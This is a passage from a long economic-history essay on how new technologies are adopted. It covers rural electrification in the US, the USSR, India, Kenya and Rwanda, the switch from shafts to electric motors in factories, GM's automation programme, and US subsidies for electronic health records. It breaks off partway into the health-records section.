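By 1930 about 85% of nonfarm homes in America had electricity, but only about 10% of farms did. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) traces the gap to the cost of lines. A mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but only about three in the country. In 1923 the power companies' trade association built twelve trial lines for 359 rural families and lost $8,000 on an investment of $94,000.

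Farm families may still have valued electricity at more than it cost to supply. From changes in land values, housing and incomes, Lewis and Severnini estimate that the average rural family would have given up 21% of its annual income to live in a home with electricity. They calculate that the benefits exceeded the cost of extending the grid even with fewer than three farms per mile of line. That figure depends on a model of how people choose where to live, but it suggests one reason private companies held back. A company earned only what customers paid for power, while much of the gain went to farmers through better homes and more valuable land.

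### The Rural Electrification Administration

In May 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) to lend money for power lines to farms. Kitchens and Fishback (2013), in *Flip the Switch*, report that the REA lent more than $227 million in its first five years. The loans ran for 25 years at about 3% interest, when private lenders would have charged 5 or 6%. Private companies could apply, but many did not because the agency insisted on low prices for customers. About 90% of the money went to cooperatives, which were non-profit companies owned by their customers. A farmer who joined one risked only a $5 membership fee.

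A typical loan of $230,000 paid for 250 miles of line and about 800 customers, or 3.2 per mile, which is about the density that private companies had considered hopeless. The agency's engineers helped make it workable by doubling the distance between poles and organising construction like an assembly line, which lowered the cost of a mile of line from about $2,000 to $850. At that density, the cost of line per customer fell from about $625 to about $265.

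The agency also funded complementary work. It wrote a model law for setting up cooperatives, which 23 states had passed by 1940, and trained managers and bookkeepers. It negotiated with the companies that sold cooperatives their power and turned down projects when the price was too high.

By 1940 the loans had paid for more than 250,000 miles of line and connected about 956,000 farms, more than power companies had connected in the previous 53 years. By 1950 over 90% of American farms had electricity. The programme was also cheap, because borrowers repaid almost everything. Kitchens and Fishback estimate that the low interest rates were a subsidy worth 18 to 26% of the money lent, or roughly $41 million to $59 million.

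### Loans, recovery and private building

Some of those farms would have got power anyway. The share of farms with electricity rose from 3.2% in 1925 to 10% in 1930 without any federal programme. The REA's 956,000 farms were about 14% of the country's 6.8 million, so its lending connected farms about twice as fast as private companies had in the late 1920s. This rough comparison probably understates the agency's effect, because the Depression had left both farmers and power companies short of money.

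Farming was also recovering from the Depression in these years, and the government was spending heavily on other programmes. To separate the effect of the loans from these influences, Kitchens and Fishback compared changes between about 1930 and 1940 in 1,377 mostly rural counties that received different amounts of REA money per farm. They controlled for each county's starting conditions and other federal grants and loans. They also controlled for distance from power stations and transmission lines, because the agency favoured places that were cheap to supply.

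The average REA county received $77 per farm in 1967 dollars. Kitchens and Fishback estimate that this raised the county's total farm output by about 3%, in a decade when output fell by about 12%. The value of farmland and buildings per acre fell by about 16% instead of 20%. Crop output rose, and infant mortality fell faster than it would have otherwise. The effects on shops and factories were small, and the effect on population was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

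They found that later REA loans did not predict how counties had changed in the 1920s, before the agency existed, so the agency probably wasn't just picking counties that were already doing better. But a county's distance from the grid explains only 3.3% of the variation in loans per farm. Much of the rest may reflect how well local farmers had organised, and well-organised farmers might have recovered faster from the Depression even without the loans. The 1920s result can't rule this out because that decade had no comparable recovery.

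The lines private companies built after 1935 are another source of uncertainty, because the main equation has no separate term for them. Allowing for distance helps, since private companies would also have built near the existing grid first. If companies abandoned planned lines once a cooperative arrived, some REA money replaced private money. The comparison understates what electricity did for farms if companies built more in counties without loans.

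### Creating demand

Repayment of the REA's loans depended on farmers buying enough power, so the agency campaigned to raise use. *Meet Mr. Kilowatt* (Free, 2017) describes booklets listing some 200 uses for electricity on a farm, from milking machines to heated beds for growing vegetables out of season. Three-person teams that included an agricultural engineer visited farms to demonstrate equipment. A travelling show with appliance makers and cooperative staff had drawn more than 400,000 people by the end of 1940.

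Another federal agency, the Electric Home and Farm Authority, supported the advertising with credit, financing wiring and appliances on easier terms than private lenders. Its loans began in the Tennessee Valley, and from 1937 the REA offered them elsewhere. The authority also pressed manufacturers for simpler models and claimed to have halved the cost of one electric range.

After a year, 84% of farm customers in one area owned electric irons and radios, and 63% owned washing machines, according to the REA's own figures. The figures include no comparison with places the campaigns did not reach. The lines and cheap loans may have mattered more than the advertising.

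### The effect of an early start

Lewis and Severnini followed American counties to the year 2000 to see whether getting electricity early made a lasting difference. More than 600 large power plants opened between 1930 and 1960, and a plant nearby made it cheaper to supply farms. Companies chose sites based on fuel, water and city demand. Rural customers could have used less than a tenth of the output, so they are unlikely to have influenced where plants were built.

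Farmland values rose soon after a power plant opened nearby, but local wages and other industries barely changed. The larger effects came later. By 2000, counties that got power early had 16% more people than similar counties that got it late, even though electricity had reached nearly the whole country by 1960. The additional jobs were in construction, services and trade, and most of the growth was near cities.

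They argue that electricity helped solve a coordination problem. Families leaving the cities after the war wanted to live where others were moving, and early power drew them to particular places. An early start can therefore have lasting effects even when every county ends up with the same technology. But the counties electrified early probably drew much of their growth from other counties, since a family that moved to one suburb would otherwise have moved to another. The 16% is a good measure of early electrification's local effect but not of its national effect.

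### The Soviet plan of 1920

The Soviet government used electrification mainly to build industry. In February 1920, during the civil war, it set up the State Commission for the Electrification of Russia, or GOELRO. By December the commission, led by the engineer Gleb Krzhizhanovsky, had drawn up a plan to build 30 regional power stations with a total capacity of 1.75 million kilowatts. The plan aimed to raise output to 8.8 billion kWh a year within 10 to 15 years. Russia had produced about 1.9 billion kWh in 1913 and about 0.5 billion in 1920.

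The first stations took several years. Kashira, south of Moscow, opened in 1922, Shatura, which burned peat, in 1925, and the Volkhov hydroelectric station in 1926. National output passed its pre-war level in about 1925 and the plan's target in 1931. It reached 13.5 billion kWh in 1932, when a huge dam on the Dnieper began producing power.

These output figures are probably roughly accurate. Western economists rejected the official growth rates for Soviet industry as a whole, which depended on misleading prices, but they generally accepted figures for physical output, such as kilowatt-hours. The Soviet claim to have fulfilled the plan early is more doubtful, because national output includes stations outside the plan, and the Svir station near Leningrad, which was part of the plan, opened only in 1933.

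Some of the growth was recovery from the civil war rather than a result of the plan. Engineers had proposed a dam on the Volkhov before 1914, and a different government might well have built some of the same stations, though probably not as many in the same time.

The Soviet electrification drive raised output very quickly, but most rural homes waited decades for power. Industry used roughly two thirds of the electricity, and planners often built power stations and factories together, so large customers were ready when the power arrived. Households lagged far behind. In 1940 agriculture used about 1% of the country's electricity, although about two thirds of the population lived in the countryside, and only about 4% of collective farms had any power. By 1950 about 15% of collective farms had power, compared with more than 90% of American farms.

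### India's 300-person rule

In 2005 India's government launched the Rajiv Gandhi Grameen Vidyutikaran Yojana (RGGVY), a programme to extend or improve electricity supply in more than 400,000 villages. Poor households got free connections. By 2011 the programme had cost about $5.45 billion and connected 17.5 million households, roughly one in five of the rural households that had lacked power.

In the first wave of funding, a village qualified only if at least one of its neighbourhoods had more than 300 people. Burlig and Preonas studied more than 10,000 villages near this cutoff that had only one neighbourhood. A village with 290 people is unlikely to differ much from one with 310, so they could treat any sudden difference at the cutoff as an effect of the programme. Local officials couldn't have inflated the numbers, because the programme relied on a 2001 census. To study villages of every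 size, Burlig and Preonas also compared districts that got money early with districts that got it later. This comparison assumes parallel growth, as Lane's study of South Korea does.

The programme increased access. Among villages just above the cutoff, the share with electricity for businesses rose by about 4 percentage points, from 44%. In the early districts, about 14% of previously unconnected households gained a connection, and average household consumption rose by 4 kWh a month. Satellite images also showed villages becoming brighter at night.

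Three to five years later, Burlig and Preonas found no clear change in spending per person, jobs, the number of firms or school enrolment in villages near the cutoff. They could rule out a rise in spending per person of more than 2%.

But the rule changed access in only a few villages, so even a large benefit from electricity would barely have changed the average. Burlig and Preonas scaled up their results to estimate the effect of giving a small village full access. They could rule out only spending gains above about 26%. Their best estimate was a small loss, but a gain of 10 or 15% would also fit the data. The study is strong evidence that the programme changed little in small villages within five years, but weaker evidence that electricity itself had little effect.

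### Why village size changes the return

Burlig and Preonas estimate annual returns of 0% for fully electrifying a village of 300 people, 13% for one of 1,000 and 33% for one of 2,000. The calculation values electricity by how much more households would be willing to pay for it than they actually pay. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, this extra value is:

value = price × quantity / (2 × elasticity)

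Burlig and Preonas use a price of 2.64 rupees per kWh and an elasticity of 0.62, meaning that electricity use falls by 0.62% when the price rises by 1%. In the smaller villages, a newly connected household uses about 54 kWh a month, which makes the connection worth about 1,380 rupees a year. In the larger ones, it uses about 73 kWh a month, worth about 1,880 rupees a year. Laying lines costs about 1.8 million rupees per village, whatever its size, plus 2,200 rupees per household.

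The table uses these numbers and assumes five people per household, with no growth or inflation.

| Village population | Cost per household (rupees) | Yearly value per household (rupees) | Years to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 32,200 | 1,380 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 11,200 | 1,380 | 8 |
| 2,000 | 6,700 | 1,880 | 4 |

Most of the difference comes from dividing the cost of the lines among more households. A second method, based on changes in spending, produces similar results for the smallest and largest villages but puts a village of 1,000 people's chance of recovering its costs at less than 10%. Estimates for larger villages are also very imprecise. Full access might nearly double spending per person there, but it might also have no effect. In villages of more than 3,000 people, the number of firms rose by about 10%, which is some evidence that businesses there found a use for the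 power.

### Kenya's randomised prices

Before 2015, connecting to the grid cost a rural Kenyan household a fixed $398, when most rural people earned under $1,000 a year. Many homes close to a power line were not connected to it. To find out how many more households would connect at a lower price, Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019), in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, worked with the government's Rural Electrification Authority in 150 communities. They chose 75 at random and gave households there eight weeks to accept a discount. Every household in a community was offered the same price, and the other 75 communities still paid the full price.

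| Price of a connection | Discount | Share of households that connected |
|---|---|---|
| $398 | none | 1.3% |
| $284 | 29% | about 7% |
| $171 | 57% | 23.7% |
| Free | 100% | about 95% |

Officials had expected far more households to connect at $171, the price later used in a national programme, than did. Households were willing to pay about $147 each on average. Connecting everyone in a community would cost about $739 per household, five times as much.

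Some families wanted electricity but couldn't raise the money in eight weeks. In a survey before the experiment, 58% said they would pay $171, but only 27% said they would if they had to find the money in six weeks. Lack of credit therefore held demand down. But even the answers given without a deadline imply an average value of about $447, well below the cost, and people tend to overstate in surveys what they would pay.

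Lee and colleagues surveyed households about 16 and 32 months after connection and found no meaningful change in assets, spending, health or children's test scores. An index combining the economic results rose by 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.12. Newly connected households used very little power, about 11 kWh a month in the later survey, and spent about a dollar a month less on kerosene. Some bought televisions or irons. People reported being more satisfied with their lives, though they may have been trying to please the interviewers.

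Average effects can hide large differences between households. *Does Household Electrification Supercharge Economic Development?* (Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, 2019) compares households that would pay between $171 and $284 for a connection with those that would connect only at a lower price or for free. The households willing to pay more acquired many more kinds of appliances, and their assets and employment appeared to rise more. They were also richer and better educated. The sample is small and most of these differences are uncertain, but they suggest that free connections mostly add households that will make little use of them.

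Politics can also divert money from the places that would benefit most. In *The Distribution of Power*, Wolfram, Berkouwer and colleagues (2024) found that areas of Kenya that supported the government got 35 to 42% more household and village electrification than the official formula implied.

### Rwanda after ten years

A common objection to the Indian and Kenyan results is that economic change takes longer than three or five years. Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues tested this in *Adoption of Electricity in Rural Rwanda 10 Years after Connection*, a study of 41 rural communities, most of which had been on the grid for more than eight years. Rwanda's national programme raised the share of households with electricity from 6% in 2009 to 54% in 2023, one of the fastest expansions in Africa.

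Among homes within about 50 metres of a line, 82% had a connection, hardly more than in 2015. The share was only 51% across whole communities, because many homes were too far from the lines. The typical connected household used 4 kWh a month, enough for a few lamps and a phone charger. Only 23% owned any electrical device other than a lamp, phone or radio, and 4.5% used one to earn money.

Utility records covering 147,000 rural customers show that electricity use peaked soon after connection and then tapered off. Power in these areas was fairly reliable, and cutting the price by almost half raised use among the smallest customers by only a little over 10%. Blackouts and high prices therefore explain little of the low demand.

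The study shows that electricity use didn't grow with time alone, at least within ten years. It can't measure the effect of electricity on incomes because it doesn't compare these communities with similar ones that had no grid. Masselus and colleagues point out that small solar systems could supply most of what these homes use at a much lower cost than the grid.

### What separates the successes from the failures

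Differences in method may explain part of the gap between countries. Kenya has the only randomised experiment among these cases, while the American studies have to control for everything else that differed between counties, which is difficult. In 2011 Taryn Dinkelman found that electrification in South Africa raised women's employment by 9 to 9.5 percentage points, from a base of 7%. She estimated the effect using the steepness of the land, which makes lines more expensive. Lee and colleagues report in their review that other researchers later found steepness was also correlated with employment in places that had no electricity.

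The American studies also used land values, which rise when a place becomes more pleasant to live in. Most of the results from Kenya and India concern income, spending and work. Electricity might have improved life in Kenyan homes in ways those measures miss, but people who valued those improvements highly should have been willing to pay more for a connection or to use more power.

Income and complements probably explain more. American income per person when the REA began was about eight times that of Kenya and India when their programmes started, so more farmers could afford pumps, motors and washing machines. Many American farms were already businesses that could sell more if they produced more.

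India provides a closer test because it allows a comparison of places under the same programme. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Robert Fetter and Faraz Usmani of areas that grow guar, a bean whose price soared when the oil and gas industry needed it for drilling. Electrification created more non-farm jobs in villages that benefited from the boom, where power was more valuable because people had a profitable way to use it.

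How a programme chooses its customers also matters. Before the REA would lend to a cooperative, the cooperative had to find members, plan its lines and show that sales of power would repay the loan. This requirement excluded many places where farmers would have used little power, so the American results come from favourable places and may not hold for those the agency turned down. The free connections in India and Kenya had no such requirement.

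Charging full price is a cruder way to select users, because it excludes people who would benefit but have no savings. Loans can reach some of those people, as the REA's did, but only if the electricity helps them earn or save enough to repay, which it probably won't for households that use 4 or 11 kWh a month.

For a power line to be worthwhile, the number of customers multiplied by what electricity is worth to each of them must cover its cost, so density alone can be misleading. Lines with only three customers a mile succeeded in the United States because each farm used a lot of power, while connecting Kenyan homes about 50 metres apart still wasn't worth the cost.

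In today's rich countries, rural electrification generally followed the growth of industry. Masselus and colleagues suggest that African governments could similarly start with rural towns, industrial zones and businesses that already need power. That would connect fewer homes at first, but more of the electricity would go to people with a use for it. Many governments consider electricity a right, however, and on that view a household's claim to a connection doesn't depend on how much power it will use.

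## Reorganising work: electric motors in factories

Unlike the rural homes of Kenya and Rwanda, American factories at the end of the nineteenth century were full of machines and already paid for power. Yet they took more than 40 years to switch to electric motors, and their productivity surged only near the end of that period. Paul David made this delay famous in 1990, when he compared the electric generator with the computer to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. He argued that complements were missing, because motors paid off fully only in factories with a different layout, machines and work routines, and owners were slow to build such factories.

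### From one engine to a motor on every machine

Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) traces the change through the reports of engineers who took part in it. In a typical steam-powered factory, one engine turned a metal shaft that ran the length of each floor's ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working. Turning them used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

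Factories probably began using electric motors in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison started selling electric power. At first, owners just replaced the engine with a motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The mill could now use cheap power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor.

In the 1890s some factories adopted "group drive", splitting their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet each. Managers could stop one group while the others ran, and group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But energy made up only 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so even a 25% saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

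The larger gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak load. But it removed the overhead shafts and belts, so managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, keep materials moving steadily forward, and run cranes overhead. Buildings could also be lighter, since the roof no longer held up tons of metal. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. The typical gain was probably smaller, because those reports came from people enthusiastic enough about motors to discuss them at engineering meetings.

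### Why the gain came in the 1920s

Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how far the productivity gain trailed the motors.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

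By 1919 motors supplied more than half of factory power, but output per hour had risen only 28% in 20 years, and output per unit of capital had fallen. Over the next decade output per hour rose 72% and output per unit of capital rose by half. Nobody collected statistics on how factories distributed power, but Devine infers from textbooks and engineering debates that unit drive, with a motor for each machine, became usual only after the First World War, and that most motors installed before then turned shafts.

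Several other changes had to happen before factories could reorganise around electric motors. Machine tools came with pulleys for belts, and in 1904 the largest lathe makers had adapted only about 30% of their models to take a motor. Cheap power from utilities also came late. In 1909 manufacturers generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, but by 1919 they bought it for 57%.

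Old factories were the other obstacle. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) attribute much of the delay to plants that still worked well enough with steam or water power. Owners kept these plants, as British soda makers had kept theirs, and added motors. The investment boom of the 1920s gave firms a reason to build new plants, which they could design around unit drive.

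The labour market also changed in the 1920s, for reasons that had little to do with electricity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and had more reason to save labour. David and Wright think electrification and the changes in the labour market together caused the surge in productivity. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which supports their view because it suggests causes common to all manufacturing. Estimates usually attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's productivity growth in manufacturing to electrification.

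### Evidence from individual factories

David's account rests on national and industry totals, and later researchers have tested it on smaller units. In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron (2025) followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina, where the share using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Damron compared the change in each mill after it switched with the change in mills that did not switch in the same years, so lasting differences in management could not explain the result. Electrified mills raised output per worker by 10%, or 9% after allowing for their additional machinery and power. They didn't run more night shifts or make noticeably better cloth, so the gain most likely came from better organisation of the work.

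Mills that ran entirely on electricity far outperformed mills that combined it with steam or water power. This fits David's view that partial electrification brought little benefit, although well-run mills may have been more likely to convert fully.

A 9% gain is far too small to explain the national surge. If 78% of mills gained 9%, the industry gained about 7% over two decades, whereas productivity in American manufacturing rose about 76% in the 1920s alone. Cotton mills may have had less to gain than other factories. Damron's figures for other industries suggest that new plants also gained more than converted ones. Electrified factories in those industries produced over 30% more per worker than the rest, but the difference was smaller when Damron followed the same plants from 1915 to 1920. This evidence is only suggestive, because the same pattern would appear if better firms were more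 likely to choose electricity.

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) challenges the idea of a long delay more directly. Early power lines could not carry electricity far at reasonable cost, so only factories near a hydroelectric station had it cheaply. Fiszbein and colleagues compared high-power industries with low-power ones, in American cities within 70 km of a station and in cities farther away. Near the stations, high-power industries were already pulling ahead in output per worker by 1900. By 1920, the gap between a high-power industry and a lower-power one had grown about 10% more near the stations than elsewhere. Within ten years of electricity arriving, high-power industries also used more capital and a different mix of workers. The long delay reappeared when the researchers compared industries nationally without regard to location.

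This evidence suggests that factories reorganised fairly quickly once they had cheap power, and that the national delay came largely from waiting for the grid. That makes a much stronger case for concentrated investment than David's account does, because money can build power stations and lines. The result for 1900 is hard to accept in full, since motors then supplied under 5% of factory power nationally, and some of the early gain may have come from cheaper energy without any new layout. The study also measures the industries that stood to gain most, in the best locations, so it shows that a long wait wasn't inevitable but doesn't establish that an average factory could have avoided one.

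### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a factory takes work that national statistics mostly don't count as investment. If a firm's engineers spend a year redesigning the production line, the firm appears to have paid them to produce nothing. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains that measured productivity growth is therefore too low while firms make these uncounted investments, and too high later, when the gains arrive with no recorded investment to explain them.

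In a simple example, an economy uses 100 units of labour and equipment a year to produce 100 units of goods. For three years, it moves 10 units of labour and equipment a year from making goods to reorganising work. Each unit used for reorganisation adds 0.3 units to output every year from the following year on.

| Year | Goods produced | Reorganisation work | Measured productivity | Productivity with everything counted |
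|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 93 | 10 | 93 | 100 |
| 3 | 96 | 10 | 96 | 100 |
| 4 | 109 | 0 | 109 | 100 |

A statistician who counts only goods sees productivity fall by 10% and later jump by more than 13% in one year. The last column counts reorganisation as output when firms do it, and afterwards as capital that earns a return. Measured this way, productivity stays constant, because the extra 9 units in year 4 are the return on the 30 units invested. A real technology would also raise productivity in the last column, but the dip and the jump would still appear in the official figures.

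Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official level if the hidden investment that goes with computers and software were counted. Their 2018 draft put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004, so it widened over the next 13 years. They infer the hidden investment from how highly the stock market values firms that own computers and software, so the estimate is only as good as investors' judgement.

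If the economy in the example packed all 30 units of reorganisation into year 1, measured productivity would drop to 70 that year but reach 109 in year 2, two years earlier than at the slower pace. This assumes that hurried reorganisation works as well as the slower kind, which time compression diseconomies give reason to doubt. The curve also has a weakness as a guide to policy, because at the bottom of the dip a firm that is reorganising well looks the same in the statistics as one that is wasting its money, until its productivity rises.

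### How French cotton mills learned

Two studies separate the problem of organising work from the problem of paying for machines. The first covers cotton spinning in France, which households did at home before mechanisation. Spinning firms appeared only with the new machines, around 1800, so every firm in the records had already adopted the technology. Differences in productivity between them must therefore have some other cause.

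Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2024), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, found that the early mills varied widely in productivity and that many did badly. Nobody knew how best to lay out a mill, so owners learned by trial and error. Productivity rose quickly in the following decades, mainly because the worst mills closed and new ones opened with better methods. French industries that had adopted new technology without needing to reorganise, such as papermaking, did not show this pattern. A shortage of capital could also have kept weak mills weak, and the evidence for the role of layout rests partly on ruling out other explanations. But a shortage of capital alone would hardly explain the contrast with the other industries.

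An earlier study suggests that policy can speed up one part of this process. During the Napoleonic Wars, a blockade kept British yarn out of some French regions much more effectively than others, for reasons unrelated to their spinning industries. Juhász (2014), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, found that the better-protected regions built more mechanised spinning capacity. Firms in regions with more capacity after the war were also more productive 30 years later. The blockade worked like a temporary subsidy, paid by buyers of yarn through higher prices. Firms built mills sooner, but they still took decades to learn which ones worked well.

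### A better die in Pakistan

The second study took place in Sialkot, Pakistan, where firms make footballs by hand from panels that workers cut out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues designed a die that wasted less material by fitting the panels closer together, and gave it free to a random selection of firms. Their paper *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017) reports what happened.

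J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* describes a study of 132 firms divided into three groups. One group received the die, a blueprint and a 30-minute demonstration, another received only cash equal to the die's price, and the third received nothing. The die's savings were modest, but they mattered to firms with an average profit margin of 8%. Fifteen months later, few firms were using it. A lack of money to buy the die can't explain why firms that had received one weren't using it.

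The obstacle was how firms paid their workers. Most paid cutters and printers by the piece, so a worker gained nothing from saving leather and lost money if a new tool slowed him down, as the die did at first. Some workers told their employers that the die was no good. Atkin and colleagues then offered one cutter and one printer in some firms a one-time payment of about a month's earnings if they showed the owner that they had mastered the die. The payment was tiny for the firm, but it raised adoption significantly.

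Pay may not have been the only cause. The owner watched the test and may have learned for the first time that the die worked. Either way, the payment that helped was two monthly wages to the right workers. The owners could have paid this themselves at any time but mostly hadn't, presumably because they didn't know what their workers knew.

### General Motors in the 1980s

General Motors (GM), then the world's largest carmaker, made the same mistake with far more money. It lost $763 million in 1980, only the second losing year in its history. Armstrong and Shah recount in *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots* that its chief executive, Roger Smith, returned from a Toyota factory convinced that GM had to automate to compete. In 1982 GM announced a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, with 4,000 robots.

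Assembly Magazine puts GM's capital programme in the 1980s at $40 billion, and the University of Texas at Austin gives $42 billion for 1980 to 1987. Both totals include ordinary re-equipment and new plants, so GM spent less than that on automation, though nobody seems to have published a reliable figure.

GM's showpiece was the Hamtramck plant in Detroit. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *GM's Plants*, which draws on press reports of the time, it cost $500 million and opened in 1985 with 260 robots and 50 driverless carts. According to Lean Blog (2016), a Toyota adviser had warned GM against combining untested automation with a new workforce. Carts went off course, and painting robots sprayed each other instead of the cars. GM had to send some cars to an old Cadillac plant for repainting. The plant's computers produced more data than the staff had time to read, so the staff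 could not correct the robots quickly. Many of GM's high-technology plants ran below capacity for a year or more after opening. GM abandoned the Saginaw project in 1992.

Meanwhile GM owned half of New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI), a joint venture with Toyota that took the opposite approach. In 1984 the venture reopened a factory in Fremont, California, that GM had closed two years earlier. Toyota ran the plant, rehired mostly the same unionised workers and did not fill it with advanced robots. Its managers replaced dozens of narrow job categories with a few broad ones, organised workers into teams and let any worker stop the line to fix a fault.

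Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared car plants in the mid-1980s. GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, needed 40.7 hours to assemble a car, and Toyota's Takaoka plant needed 18.0 (Henderson, 2016). After adjustment for differences in the cars and the tasks, the figures were 31 and 16 hours. Within three years of opening, NUMMI needed about 19 hours, close to Takaoka.

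Framingham was an old plant, so this comparison measures GM's traditional way of working, not its robots. NUMMI also had advantages besides its organisation. It built a car that Toyota had designed for easy assembly, and its workers had been out of their old jobs for two years, which probably made them more willing to accept new rules. Even so, the town, union and workforce were the same, which makes it hard to conclude that GM mainly lacked equipment.

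GM's share of the American car market fell from 46% in 1980 to 20% in 2009, when it went bankrupt. Helper and Henderson (2014), in *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors*, argue that the usual explanation, the cost of pensions and health care, is seriously incomplete. They point to relational contracts, understandings that nobody can write down precisely enough to enforce in court. Toyota's workers suggested ways to save labour because they trusted the firm not to dismiss them for it. GM could see Toyota's methods every day at NUMMI, but it lacked that trust and could not create it through capital spending.

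The programme's speed also did damage. Ford and Chrysler were too short of cash to automate as quickly, which gave their managers and workers more time to master each new machine. Some of GM's investments were right but early, since robots now weld and paint cars in almost every large plant.

### What money could hurry

Reorganisation can sometimes happen faster than GM's failure and the long delay David describes might suggest. Britain was well behind the United States in supplying cheap electricity to factories when Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926. The board built most of a national grid between 1929 and 1933, and David and Wright report that by the end of the decade British manufacturing was about as electrified as American manufacturing. Japan also caught up quickly. Both countries could buy proven motors and copy layouts that American firms had spent decades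 working out.

British manufacturing productivity grew by 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, faster than the 0.6% before the war but far below the 5% or more that American factories achieved in the 1920s. David and Wright suspect that schooling explains part of the gap. American employers could hire high-school graduates who learned new routines easily, while British apprenticeships were declining and little had replaced them. Britain had also lost export markets, which would have held back productivity in any case.

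Investment also worked well when it paid for new plants. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and installed them free, and its engineers worked out how best to use them. Utilities had far more success with firms building new premises than with firms that already owned generators. In North Carolina, corporations were much more likely to electrify than partnerships or sole owners, mainly because they had more capital. An investment boom therefore speeds up reorganisation most in a growing industry, where firms need new buildings anyway, and least where existing plants still cover their costs.

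Companies can train workers faster when someone already knows what to teach. Toyota sent hundreds of workers from the NUMMI plant to Japan to learn on its own lines, and the plant matched Toyota's productivity within a few years because Toyota had already spent decades developing the system. The first French spinning mills and the first electric factories had no one with that experience to learn from. Engineers called for machine tools designed around the motor in 1904, but a 1928 textbook still described such designs only as a trend.

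When nobody knows the best arrangement, money can help by funding many different attempts at once, much as Scherer's model of parallel designs suggests. French spinning improved because separate owners tried different layouts and the bad ones failed. GM spent far more than those owners, but it put most of the money behind one management's idea of a modern factory.

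## Paying for adoption: electronic health records in the United States and England

An electronic health record is a patient's medical file in digital form, with test results, prescriptions and doctors' notes in one system. To benefit much from it, a hospital has to change how staff order drugs, write notes and hand patients over, much as factories had to rearrange their machines around electric motors. In the 2000s the United States and England decided that hospitals were adopting these records too slowly, and spent billions to speed them up. The American government paid hospitals that adopted records and let them choose a system, while in England the government chose the systems and bought them for hospitals.

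### How the HITECH Act paid hospitals

In January 2009, President-elect Barack Obama promised that all of America's medical records would be on computers within five years, according to the Cato Institute's *Should Government Subsidize and Regulate Electronic Health Records?* Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act the following month.

From 2011 the US government paid hospitals that installed a certified system and reported "meaningful use" of it, which meant meeting a list of targets. In the first stage, for example, staff had to enter at least one drug order electronically for more than 30% of patients on medication.

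Most of the money for hospitals came through Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. The base amount was $2 million plus $200 for each discharge from the 1,150th to the 23,000th. Medicare paid its share of that amount in the first year, then three quarters, half and a quarter of that share in the next three years. A hospital with 10,000 discharges a year and a Medicare share of 45% would have received about $1.7 million in the first year and $4.2 million in all. If it had first qualified in 2014, it would have received about $2.5 million in all.

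Penalties began in the 2015 financial year. A hospital that had not met the targets lost a quarter of that year's increase in Medicare's payment rates, half of the increase in 2016, and three quarters from 2017 on. The rising penalties gave hospitals a growing reason not to wait, against the usual reasons for a buyer to delay.

About 98% of hospitals took part and received $21.8 billion in incentives, and 60% of eligible office-based practitioners received another $16.2 billion, according to *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services*. The government also spent $657 million, less than 2% of what it paid in incentives, on 62 regional centres to help with installation (*Barriers to Electronic Health Record Adoption*).

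### How much the payments sped up adoption

*Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* reports that the share of American hospitals with at least a basic electronic record rose from 9.4% in 2008 to 83.8% in 2015. The 2008 figure depends heavily on the definition. A basic record had to combine several functions, but 48% of independent hospitals had either electronic drug ordering or electronic doctors' notes that year.

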